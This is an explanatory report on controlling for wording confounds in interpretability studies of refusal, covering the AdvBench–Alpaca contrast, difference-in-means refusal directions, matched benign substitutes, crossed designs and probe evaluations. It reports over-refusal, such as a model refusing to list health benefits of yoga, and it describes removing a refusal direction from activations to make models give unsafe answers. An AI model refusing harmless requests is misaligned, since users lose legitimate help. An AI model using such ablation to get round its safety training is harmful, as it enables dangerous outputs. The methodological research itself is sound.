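# Controls for token-level confounds in interpretability studies of jailbreaks and refusal

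## How can the words of a prompt mislead a study of refusal?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions. Part of that further training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a phishing scam. A jailbreak is a method of getting an answer where the model would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks reword or encode the prompt, some put words at the start of the model's reply, and some edit the model itself. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because the request contains an alarming word.

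Interpretability researchers study how a language model arrives at a refusal and what a jailbreak does to that process, mainly by comparing the model's internal state on harmful and harmless prompts. But the two groups of prompts almost always differ in other ways too, such as vocabulary, phrasing, length and sometimes even punctuation, and any of these can affect the internal state. A researcher may therefore attribute a difference in internal state to harmfulness when the wording of the prompts caused it.

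### From words to activations

Software splits a prompt into tokens before the model receives it. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one may take several. The surface tokens of a prompt are these pieces themselves, as distinct from what they mean together. The harmful concept is the thing or act that makes a request harmful, whatever words express it. A harmless request can contain a word that sounds harmful, such as "kill" in a question about garden weeds, and a harmful request can avoid all such words.

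The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's activation into probabilities for the first token of its reply. The 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives a rough mental model in which activations in the first layers stay close to the individual tokens, middle layers build more abstract features, and late layers turn those features into output.

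Chat models wrap each user message in a template, with a few fixed marker tokens before the message and a few after it. Researchers often measure at the markers after the message, where the model is about to start its reply. These markers are the same for every prompt, so differences between measurements can't come from the measured token itself. But they can still reflect which words the message contained, because attention carries information forward from the whole message.

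### AdvBench against Alpaca

The harmful prompts in these studies very often come from AdvBench and the harmless ones usually come from Alpaca, two collections that nobody designed to be compared with each other. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AdvBench to test attacks on chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its relevant part is a set of 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, which later updates expanded to 520, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). Alpaca is a collection of everyday instructions that Stanford researchers released in 2023 together with a model trained on it.

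A typical study takes some prompts from each collection to form a contrast set. The researcher runs the model on every prompt and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then either trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "harmful" or "harmless" from the activation, or subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction in activation space. A new activation's score along that direction is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The researcher usually names the result after the label on the data, so a probe or direction derived from prompts labelled harmful is called a "harm" probe or a "harm" direction.

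Recent studies still use this design. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe to distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, but added another dataset to check whether the probe responds to harm or to scary words. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 256 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar collections, along with 256 harmless ones from Alpaca.

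### The refusal direction of 2024

Both of these studies build on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their method is difference-in-means. Write x(p) for the activation of prompt p at a given layer and position, H for the set of harmful prompts and B for the set of harmless (benign) ones. Then

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) over p in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(p) over p in B

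or in words, the mean harmful activation minus the mean harmless one. Arditi and colleagues computed r from 128 prompts of each kind, once for every layer and every template position after the message, which gave them a long list of candidates per model. They used 32 further prompts of each kind to pick one. The winner was the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most on harmful prompts, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also left out the last fifth of the layers, to avoid picking a vector that merely encodes the first word of a stock refusal.

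They then intervened on the running model in two ways. To add the direction, they replaced each activation x at the chosen layer by x + r, at every token position. To remove it, they replaced x by

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r rescaled to length one. The subtraction deletes whatever part of x lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone, and they applied it at all layers and all positions.

Both interventions worked across 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse ordinary Alpaca instructions. For instance, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

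This is strong evidence that the direction causally affects refusal, far stronger than a probe's accuracy would be. Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents. They use "refusal direction" as a functional description and allow that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. The ambiguity is hard to avoid because they discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse and harmless prompts that it was, so the harmful prompts in their contrast set are also the refused ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later distinguished the two using steering, which adds a chosen vector to activations while the model runs. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of harm, while steering along a refusal direction had little effect on that judgement.

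### What differs besides harm

An effect that seems to come from harm or refusal may instead come from the prompt's wording. A token-level confound is a difference in wording that accompanies harm in the test prompts and could produce the measured effect by itself. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in quite a few such ways.

Trigger words such as "kill" or "hack" are the obvious confound, since they are common in harmful prompts and may also occur in harmless ones. Topic is almost as obvious. Harmful instructions cluster around crime, computer intrusion and deception, while the random sample of Alpaca that Arditi and colleagues print contains requests to analyse a sentence, write a Memorial Day speech and say how much sleep a person needs. A direction that separates "about crime" from "about grammar and daily life" would separate these two groups very well, but it would also activate on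 a history student's question about a famous robbery.

The harmful and harmless prompts also differ, more subtly, in register, the manner of a text. Most of the printed examples in both groups are commands, but three of the five harmful ones ask for step-by-step instructions, a tutorial or a guide, and none of the five harmless ones does. Length differs too, from 11 to 15 words in the harmful examples and from 6 to 13 in the harmless ones. Ten sentences are far too few to estimate anything from, but they show the kinds of features to count. These differences come from the sources of the prompts. One team wrote prompts to provoke refusals and another assembled instructions to train a helpful model, so every habit of either team becomes a difference between the groups.

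Most studies at the time used existing collections of queries, but Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) generated new ones for *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wanted any separation between harmful and harmless queries to come from harm and not from "other spurious features, like formats or lengths". They therefore generated the queries in pairs around a shared verb, with nearly equal average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

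A prompt's harm score can mostly reflect its last token. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, in small chat models that they built from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in harm scores across prompts. In their data, 84% of the harmful instructions end in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers consider this difference consistent with the result but do not claim to have proved that it is the cause. They stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

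Their figures also show that the template markers give only partial protection. Along the refusal direction, measured at the last marker in a late layer, the instruction's final token still explained between 19 and 57% of the variation, though that is much less than 97%.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of a confound is easiest to follow in an invented case with one trigger word. Suppose that the activation of a prompt is

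h = y·u + t·v

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger word and 0 if it doesn't. The vectors u and v are at right angles, u has length 1 and v has length 2. So this model does represent harm, along u, and it represents the word more strongly, along v. Suppose further that the word occurs in 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones.

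The mean harmful activation is then u + 0.8v and the mean harmless activation is 0.05v. Their difference is

r = u + 0.75v

A researcher would call r the harm direction because the groups were labeled "harmful" and "harmless". But the word part of r has length 1.5 and the harm part has length 1, so r points about 56 degrees away from u. A prompt's "harm" score is the dot product of its activation h and r. A harmless prompt with the word has activation v and scores v · r = 0.75 × 2² = 3, which is three times the score of a harmful prompt without the word, whose activation is u and whose score is u · r = 1.

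If we instead choose the prompts so that the word is equally frequent in both groups, the two v terms cancel, whatever the shared rate is, and the difference in means is u alone. The same two prompts then score 0 and 1, in the right order.

| Prompt | Share of its group in the original set | Activation | Score along u + 0.75v | Score with word rates equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 80% | u + v | 4 | 1 |
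| Harmful, without the word | 20% | u | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, with the word | 5% | v | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless, without the word | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, an intervention would not expose the mistake either. Using the formula above to remove r from the activation of a harmful prompt with the word leaves about −0.23u + 0.08v, so the positive harm part is gone, along with nearly all of the word part. The removal therefore stops the refusal whether the model refuses because of harm or because of the word. Adding r to a harmless prompt raises both parts. The two interventions of 2024 would therefore succeed in either case, and a researcher could not infer from their success which case is true.

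In real activations, the harm and vocabulary directions may not be orthogonal, a prompt is not represented by just two binary features, and balancing one word does not balance the others. The example shows only that a model can have a real harm signal even when the "harm" direction a study finds is misleading. Only an experiment can show how much word choice contributes to that direction in an actual model.

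### Why high accuracy does not expose the confound

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples it has not seen. They might hold back a fifth of the prompts, train on the rest, and report the accuracy on the held-out prompts. This can detect a probe that has memorised its training prompts, but not one that relies on a confound. The held-out prompts come from the same two collections as the training prompts, so the trigger word predicts the label equally well in both.

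In the invented example, a rule that labels a prompt harmful whenever its score along u + 0.75v exceeds 0.5 would be 97.5% accurate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts from the original collections. It would label every harmful prompt correctly and be wrong only on the 5% of harmless prompts that contain the word. Few people would be alarmed by that accuracy. But if half of the prompts in each group contained the word, the same rule would be right only 75% of the time, and if every harmless prompt contained it, the rule would label all of them harmful.

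A classifier can do even better than 97.5% without any information about harm. If five wording cues each appear in 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, independently of one another, then a rule that calls a prompt harmful when it shows two or more of them is correct about 98.5% of the time. Independence is an idealisation, since real cues overlap, but real collections also contain many more than five. So a probe's score of 98 or 99% on AdvBench against Alpaca is what one would expect whether the probe tracked harm or a handful of habits of phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pattern, with accuracies above 98% on the original datasets and drops of up to 99 percentage points on others.

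Repeating the measurement on another model doesn't remove a token-level confound if the prompts stay the same. For 21 of their 25 pretraining datasets, Chang and colleagues found that the harm scores of models from separate pretraining runs correlated at about 0.99, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when they compared only prompts with the same final token. A good part of the apparent stability in how the models represented harm therefore came from how the prompts ended.

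A classifier uses whatever predicts the label in its training data, including accidents of how people wrote the examples. Language researchers call these accidents dataset artefacts, and prompts written for an experiment contain them too. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tests whether models use the meaning of an instruction by comparing sensible instructions with irrelevant and misleading ones on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. By coincidence, most of the templates in one misleading group contained both quotation marks and question marks, while most of those in another contained only question marks. Punctuation had a large effect among the irrelevant templates, and extra runs with the punctuation changed were needed to show that it did not account for the whole gap in performance.

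One answer from the same field is to write test examples in close pairs, where a small edit flips the correct label. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, in ten types of 25, that resemble unsafe prompts in their vocabulary. Some use a word with a second, innocent sense ("execute a plan"), some use a figure of speech ("kill time"), and others name a harmless target, a fictional setting or a historical event. The team also made 200 unsafe counterparts by minimally editing the safe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" share the same alarming verb, so the verb alone is not enough to predict the label.

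XSTest measures over-refusal, which it attributes to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Interpretability researchers have since used it to check their probes and directions, but it only partly suits that purpose. All of its prompts are questions, whereas AdvBench consists of instructions, so a probe trained on AdvBench that does badly on XSTest may have failed because of the vocabulary or because of the switch from instructions to questions. Separating these explanations requires a matched benign substitute, a harmless prompt that keeps the wording and structure of a particular harmful one and changes only what makes it harmful.

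## How is a matched benign substitute built and checked?

A language model computes its activations from the tokens it receives, so identical prompts produce identical activations. A harmful prompt and its benign substitute must therefore differ in at least one token. Within a single pair, the researcher can only choose which tokens differ and where they appear.

The position at which activations are measured matters because attention in these models brings in information only from earlier tokens. If two prompts share their first nine tokens, their activations at those nine positions are the same in every layer. The difference begins at the first changed token and can spread to every later position. A measurement at the changed token mixes the word's identity with its meaning, which is a reason to measure at a later token that both prompts share.

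The template markers after the message affect refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that leaving them out reduced refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The harmful prompt and its benign substitute therefore need exactly the same template.

### Degrees of matching

The table below shows an invented harmless counterpart, for each degree of matching, to one mildly harmful request, "How do I install a hidden camera in my tenant's flat?" The last row uses a reworded harmful prompt, "I bought a hidden camera for my tenant's flat. How do I install it?"

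| What the pair shares | Harmless counterpart | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | What does the law say about cameras in rented homes? | Register, length and most of the words |
| The sentence frame | How do I bake a sponge cake in my neighbour's oven? | Topic, tone and frequency of the content words |
| Everything but one phrase | How do I install a smoke alarm in my tenant's flat? | The replaced phrase and all its associations |
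| The trigger word, in a harmless sense | How do I fit a hidden hinge in my tenant's wardrobe? | The words around the trigger word, and so the topic |
| The word at the measured position ("it") | I bought a smoke alarm for my tenant's flat. How do I install it? | The earlier words, which attention carries forward |

Prompts matched by topic can still differ in grammatical form. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse political persuasion while still answering other questions about politics, and tested it on 1,539 pairs of prompts matched by topic. In both pairs they print, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. For example, one prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and its partner tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious. The other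 pairs probably differ in the same way, because the harmless prompts had to ask for facts or explanations and the harmful ones for things like persuasion or propaganda. This matters little when testing which requests a model refuses, but a probe trained on the activations from these pairs could do very well by detecting commands.

Matching a harmful request's frame and matching its harmful terms are separate controls, and a model can fail on one while passing the other. *PatchBench* (2026) measures the side effects of methods that change a model's activations to block harmful requests. Some of its harmless prompts reuse the harmful terms, while others keep the frame of the harmful request without the harmful intent. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a method called AlphaSteer caused few wrongful refusals of prompts that reused the terms but many of prompts that reused the frame. Another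 method, CAST, had a larger problem with reused terms in a Gemma model. A researcher who matched only the terms would have missed most of AlphaSteer's wrongful refusals.

Replacing one phrase keeps the frame and most of the words the same, but the replaced phrase then perfectly predicts the label. If every harmful prompt mentions a spying device and every substitute mentions a household appliance, topic is still confounded with harmfulness, though only through that phrase. The minimal edits of Röttger and colleagues keep the trigger word but can still change the topic, since "kill a Python process" is about computing and "kill a person" is not.

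### Choosing the replacement

The first step is to find the phrase that makes the request harmful. A simple test is to blank out one phrase at a time and ask whether a reader would still object to the request. The model's own reaction is a poor guide to which phrase is harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports that, for harmless prompts that models refused, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered refusal although the request stayed the same. So a researcher who edits a harmful prompt until the model answers it may have removed an alarming word without removing the harm.

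The replacement should have the same grammatical role, the same number of tokens and a similar frequency in ordinary text. Token count matters because one extra token shifts every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison would line up different words. Frequency matters because how often a word appeared in the training data can affect the output, whatever the word means. The rest of the prompt, including the punctuation, stays the same.

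*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), a study outside the refusal literature, tests how well models follow a temporary definition. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours the target "forest", while the usual meaning favours the distractor "hospital". The design resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The control prompt replaces both occurrences of "doctor" with a neutral word, meaning one with weak associations, such as "class", and leaves "forest" and "hospital" unchanged.

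Wang scores each prompt x by how strongly the model prefers the target t to the distractor d:

S(x) = log P(t | x) − log P(d | x)

The interference from the familiar meaning is the average S over the neutral prompts minus the S of the conflict prompt. For the "doctor" item in a small Gemma model, the conflict prompt scored about 8.03 and the neutral prompts averaged 16.64, so the interference was 8.61. The neutral prompt with "class" scored 16.78. Any single neutral word has its own associations, so Wang picked a pool of six to eight candidates for each item and averaged over six. The average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71.

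Wang also regressed the size of the interference on frequency and token count. A tenfold difference in frequency (one Zipf unit) was associated with 0.65 more interference. The estimate for token count was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.31. This estimate doesn't justify ignoring token count in substitutes, because both variables describe the two answer words and not the neutral word. Token count also varied little, since Wang had chosen single-token answer words wherever possible.

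For activation patching, Wang required the conflict and neutral prompts to have the same number of tokens, and used only items that define a word as its opposite. Copying activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions (the defined word, the target word in the definition and the defined word's later occurrence) restored 92 to 106% of the lost preference for the target in five small models. The best two positions to copy were always those where the prompts contain different words. Adding the target word, whose token is the same in both prompts, improved recovery by a further 11 to 36 percentage points. Earlier text had therefore changed the activation of an identical token in a way that affected the answer, and the last row of the table relies on this effect.

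Wang then took the target word's activation from a different item, and recovery fell in all 142 cases. This result is harder to interpret because the other item usually differed in both target word and context. Wang notes that separating the two effects would require a donor item with the same target word.

### Checking substitutes that a language model wrote

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write them. The model may leave the request harmful, make it unanswerable, or mark it as harmless with a word like "fictional". It may also reuse a few safe subjects. Since one instruction produces all of the harmless prompts, any pattern it encourages will correlate with the label, much as the writing habits of the AdvBench and Alpaca teams did.

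Researchers usually generate more prompts than they need and then filter them. López-Ávila and colleagues generated 12,175 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 18 types that include figurative language, professional contexts and satire. They removed 157 that the safety classifier WildGuard labeled harmful, then another 63 because WildGuard did not confirm that the model under study had answered them, which left 11,955.

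These filters can introduce bias. If WildGuard reacts to wording, it will reject the harmless prompts that sound most harmful, which are the most useful ones. It rejected 0.8% of the prompts that use a word with two meanings but 6.3% of the journalistic or satirical ones. Either the writer model wrote more harmful prompts by mistake in the second category, or WildGuard misclassified more harmless ones there, and only a person reading the rejected prompts could tell which. Simple software filters also need checking. Kwon found that a trigger-word matcher had missed inflected forms and let them into the group meant to have no trigger words, and fixed this before scoring.

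A model may also refuse a harmless substitute. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training teaches models to refuse the harmless text that remains when the harmful part of a training query is removed, such as a plain request for help. Models refused this text less often as the researchers rephrased it to be less like the original queries. A close substitute keeps this kind of text by design, so researchers need to check whether the model they are studying refuses it.

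If the model refuses a benign substitute, whether to keep the pair depends on the study's aim. If the aim is to find a refusal direction, the pair should be dropped because it no longer contrasts refusal with compliance. If the aim is to find a harmfulness direction, the pair is worth keeping, as are harmful prompts that the model answers. Without these two kinds of prompt, the model refuses every harmful prompt in the set and answers every benign one, so harm and refusal coincide again, as they did in the contrast set of Arditi and colleagues.

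### Testing whether word counts still separate the sets

The researcher also trains a classifier on the text alone to find patterns in how the prompts are written across the whole set, which checking pairs one at a time can't reveal. The simplest version counts how often each word appears in a prompt and ignores word order. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many prompts. If such a classifier can sort held-out prompts into harmful and harmless, a probe could do so too without any information about harm.

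Unmatched collections fail this test badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues used a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs and got accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak detection with a similar classifier. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

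How the data is split matters as much as the classifier. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which probes models for what the writer of a message wants, holds out whole groups of phrasings so that the probe is never tested on a phrasing it trained on. On the study's deliberately bad control, which has distinctive opening words and no held-out phrasings, the probe scored a perfect 1.00 at every layer.

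Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets can also produce the opposite error. If the classifier trains on the harmful member and is tested on the harmless one, it will lean towards the wrong answer, because the two share most of their words and it has learned to associate those words with harm. Its accuracy can then drop to 50% or lower, and the set will look well matched even if one word predicts every label. Both members of a pair should therefore always be on the same side of the split.

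If word counts separate the sets, the researcher can rewrite the prompts or measure how much a probe improves on classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does the second, using probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On the ordinary test set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time and the text classifiers 83 to 86%. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60% and the text classifiers to between 36 and 39%. The probe evidently used something beyond the words, but it still lost about a third of its accuracy when the surface cues were misleading.

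A probe's advantage over a text classifier on one matched set may not carry over to another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest clearly beat a text classifier on XSTest. On OR-Bench, which other researchers built with a different method, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.640 and the four probes reached between 0.669 and 0.840.

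Another option is to leave the texts alone and test whether the result depends on particular words. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derives directions from pairs of stories with the same premise, characters and genre, in which only the concept under study changes. The two versions still often use different words. To measure this, the researchers compute a difference in means on word counts instead of activations and check how well it separates held-out stories. Ignoring common words like "the" barely changes the result, so the separation comes from other words. They then replace the most distinctive words with fillers and, as a control, replace 60 other words with the same fillers. The control distinguishes the effect of losing distinctive words from the damage that fillers do to any text.

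### Four matched prompts at a time

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this procedure in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They asked whether a model refuses in the same way when it lacks the knowledge to answer as when a request is unsafe. Their dataset consists of groups of four prompts (quadruples), with a refused prompt and an answerable control for each kind of refusal. In one quadruple, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number. The knowledge prompt asks for the number of a character in a made-up novel, and its control asks for the number of the Library of Congress. The safety prompt asks for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building, and its control asks for the number of the building's management office.

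The team defined 20 categories with GPT-5's help. For each category, they specified what the user is trying to do, one or more shared templates with a slot for the target, and anchor words that had to stay fixed, such as "phone number". GPT-4o-mini then filled in the slots. A second pass revised pairs that contained giveaway words, such as "imaginary" or "illegally", or differed greatly in form. This produced 600 pairs of refused prompts. Rule-based filters reduced them to 475, and GPT-5, used as a judge, removed another 91.

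GPT-4o-mini then wrote the controls for the remaining 384 pairs, and each control had to pass four checks:

1. It has the same opening and anchor words as its source, and a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5.
2. It is not identical to its source, and a knowledge control contains no markers of fiction.
3. A model would probably answer it.
4. The answer can be grounded and verified without local knowledge or a web search.

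Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The safety prompt about the neighbour and its control share 11 of 18 words, or 0.61, if "building" and "building's" count as one. The knowledge prompt and the Library of Congress control share only 8 of 18, or 0.44. The team gave this second pair to GPT-4o-mini as a good example, but the pair would have failed their own check.

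Both controls passed in 269 quadruples. The team ran these on six models: three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a quadruple only if every model refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, and analysed the 213 that remained. People also reviewed a sample of 75 quadruples, and their verdicts agreed well with the automated ones (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82).

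Five categories (personal data, institutional records, official documents, formal messages and impersonation) account for 92 of the 213 quadruples, while weapons, hazardous substances, extremism and self-harm together account for 27. The results therefore describe refusals of privacy and paperwork requests better than refusals of dangerous ones. Requiring six models to agree also removed many borderline cases.

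For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the control's activation at the last token from the refused prompt's and averaged the differences over quadruples. They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models at the layer where the directions agreed most. They also report that the component common to both directions has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, but this is not further evidence, because it can be calculated from the cosine c as √((1 + c)/2).

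Son and colleagues next trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The two kinds of refusal become clearly distinct only in the last layers, where the difference between them corresponds to words like "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" on the safety side. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal to activations on the controls generally increased refusals, strongly in the retrained Llama model and only slightly in the Gemma one.

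Son and colleagues' argument against a template confound does not work as stated. They reason that if shared templates alone made the two refused prompts similar, the two controls should be at least as similar to each other. The controls are in fact more similar at every layer of every model (in Llama, 0.938 against 0.898 for the refused prompts). This is what templates alone would predict, but Son and colleagues take it to rule templates out. The subtraction is a better defence because it cancels whatever a template adds equally to a prompt and its control.

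Subtracting the controls does not cancel patterns in the controls themselves. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini recommended public institutions and official processes or contact points for both kinds of control. If many controls used these, both subtractions remove some "official institution" content, which partly explains why the two directions point the same way. This pattern could also explain some of the asymmetry. Probes separated knowledge refusals from their controls with about 95% accuracy, but safety refusals with only 82 to 86%. A probe that had learned to tell invented names from famous institutions would do very well on knowledge refusals and transfer badly to safety refusals, which matches the observed results.

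Son and colleagues repeated the comparison for one model on 125 quadruples derived from XSTest. The cosine was 0.76 and the asymmetry remained, so the original result is less likely to be an accident of the prompts used. But the four checks each examine one control at a time. A word-count classifier run across the set would test more directly whether the controls contain distinctive words. Jaccard similarity can't replace that test, because the hidden-camera question and its smoke-alarm substitute have a similarity of 0.69, well above the threshold, yet the phrase "smoke alarm" always identifies the harmless one.

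### Crossing the words

Unlike a single pair, a set of prompts can avoid this last problem. An example invented for this report uses the frame "How do I … a … in my tenant's flat?" with two verbs and two objects.

| | smoke alarm | hidden camera |
|---|---|---|
| install | harmless | harmful |
| remove | harmful | harmless |

Every word now occurs equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, so no single word predicts the label. Weighting the words doesn't help either. A word-count classifier adds up one weight per word, so the two harmful prompts together score

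(install + camera) + (remove + alarm)

and the two harmless ones score

(install + alarm) + (remove + camera)

which is the same sum. The classifier therefore can't place both harmful prompts above both harmless ones, and no choice of weights gets more than three of the four right.

Combinations of words still predict the label. A classifier with a feature for "install" and "camera" appearing in the same prompt can label every prompt in the set correctly. Counts of adjacent word pairs can't separate the classes here, because "a" always comes between the verb and the object, but counts of three-word sequences such as "install a hidden" can. Some clue of this kind has to remain, because the harm depends on the combination of words.

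The same cancellation happens in activations, to the extent that the contributions of words add up. Write the activation of a prompt as

h = a(verb) + b(object) + y·u + c(verb, object)

where y·u is the harm part, as in the earlier example with one trigger word, and c is everything else that is peculiar to the combination. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful one removes a and b completely. It leaves u plus a remainder from c, which could reflect, for instance, that people write about installing smoke alarms much more often than about removing hidden cameras.

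One crossing can't separate u from that remainder, so a study would need many crossings with unrelated words. For example, another crossing could combine locking and unlocking with a theatre's fire exit and a nursery's medicine cabinet, since locking the exit is harmful but locking the cabinet is not. Averaging over the crossings should then largely cancel the effects specific to each combination and preserve the harm direction, if the model has a common one.

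The prompts would still need all the earlier checks. A landlord may remove a smoke alarm to replace it, so some readers won't call that request harmful, and a model may well answer it while refusing the one about installing a camera. The label "harmful" would then cover two quite different degrees of harm. Many pairs of verbs and objects also can't be crossed, because the object has no harmless use or the result is a question nobody would ask.

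Zhang and colleagues used crossing for the opposite purpose, to isolate the effect of alarming words from that of the request. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of an alarming word and a neutral word of equal length, adding each word to the end of each prompt. Subtracting the neutral version's activation from the alarming version's cancels the prompt and the bare fact that a word was added. They then split each difference D for prompt p and word w into four parts:

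D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is common to all combinations, A depends on the prompt, B on the word, and I on the particular combination. At the measured position, just before the reply, μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences and B for 15%, so the effect the alarming words shared was larger than the effects specific to each word.

Zhang and colleagues estimated μ from some prompts and words and tested it only on combinations in which both the prompt and the word were new. In the tenant example, a harm direction estimated from some crossings should likewise be tested on crossings with different verbs and objects, because new prompts built from the same four words would contain the same telltale combinations.

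## Do probes and features that detect harmful prompts read harm or wording?

A probe could reach high accuracy on AdvBench and Alpaca by using harm, wording or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues first tested their probes on unfamiliar datasets and compared them with word counts. They then replaced the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the structure, and finally reworded the replacements.

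The probes used the last-layer activation at the last token in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

### New collections and word counts

The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they were trained on. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other collections. These probes correctly labelled 79 to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, as harmless. But they detected at most 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and one Gemma probe detected none of those in HarmBench.

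Almost all of the errors are therefore harmful prompts labeled harmless, since the probes label most unfamiliar prompts harmless whatever their content. This may be partly because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe trained on the two could learn to label questions harmful and instructions harmless, and it would then label AdvBench's instructions harmless.

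Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and word pairs, reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on the original collections, nearly as high as the probes. So vocabulary is enough for the task. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on it, because two classifiers that are both right nearly all the time must agree on most prompts, whatever information each uses.

### Harmless substitutes and their paraphrases

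Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in four collections of harmful prompts with harmless ones that look or sound similar, while keeping the grammar and the number of words. In their example, a request about making a bomb becomes one about making "a bread". They then used probes trained only on original prompts to label these substitutes. GPT-4o also paraphrased the substitutes, keeping the harmless content but changing the sentence structure. The table gives the accuracy of probes that used Alpaca as the harmless training set.

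| Model and harmful collection | Original prompts | Harmless substitutes | Paraphrased substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

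The correct label for a substitute is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the Gemma probe flagged about three quarters of the AdvBench substitutes as harmful. Across all four collections and two harmless training sets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the substitutes.

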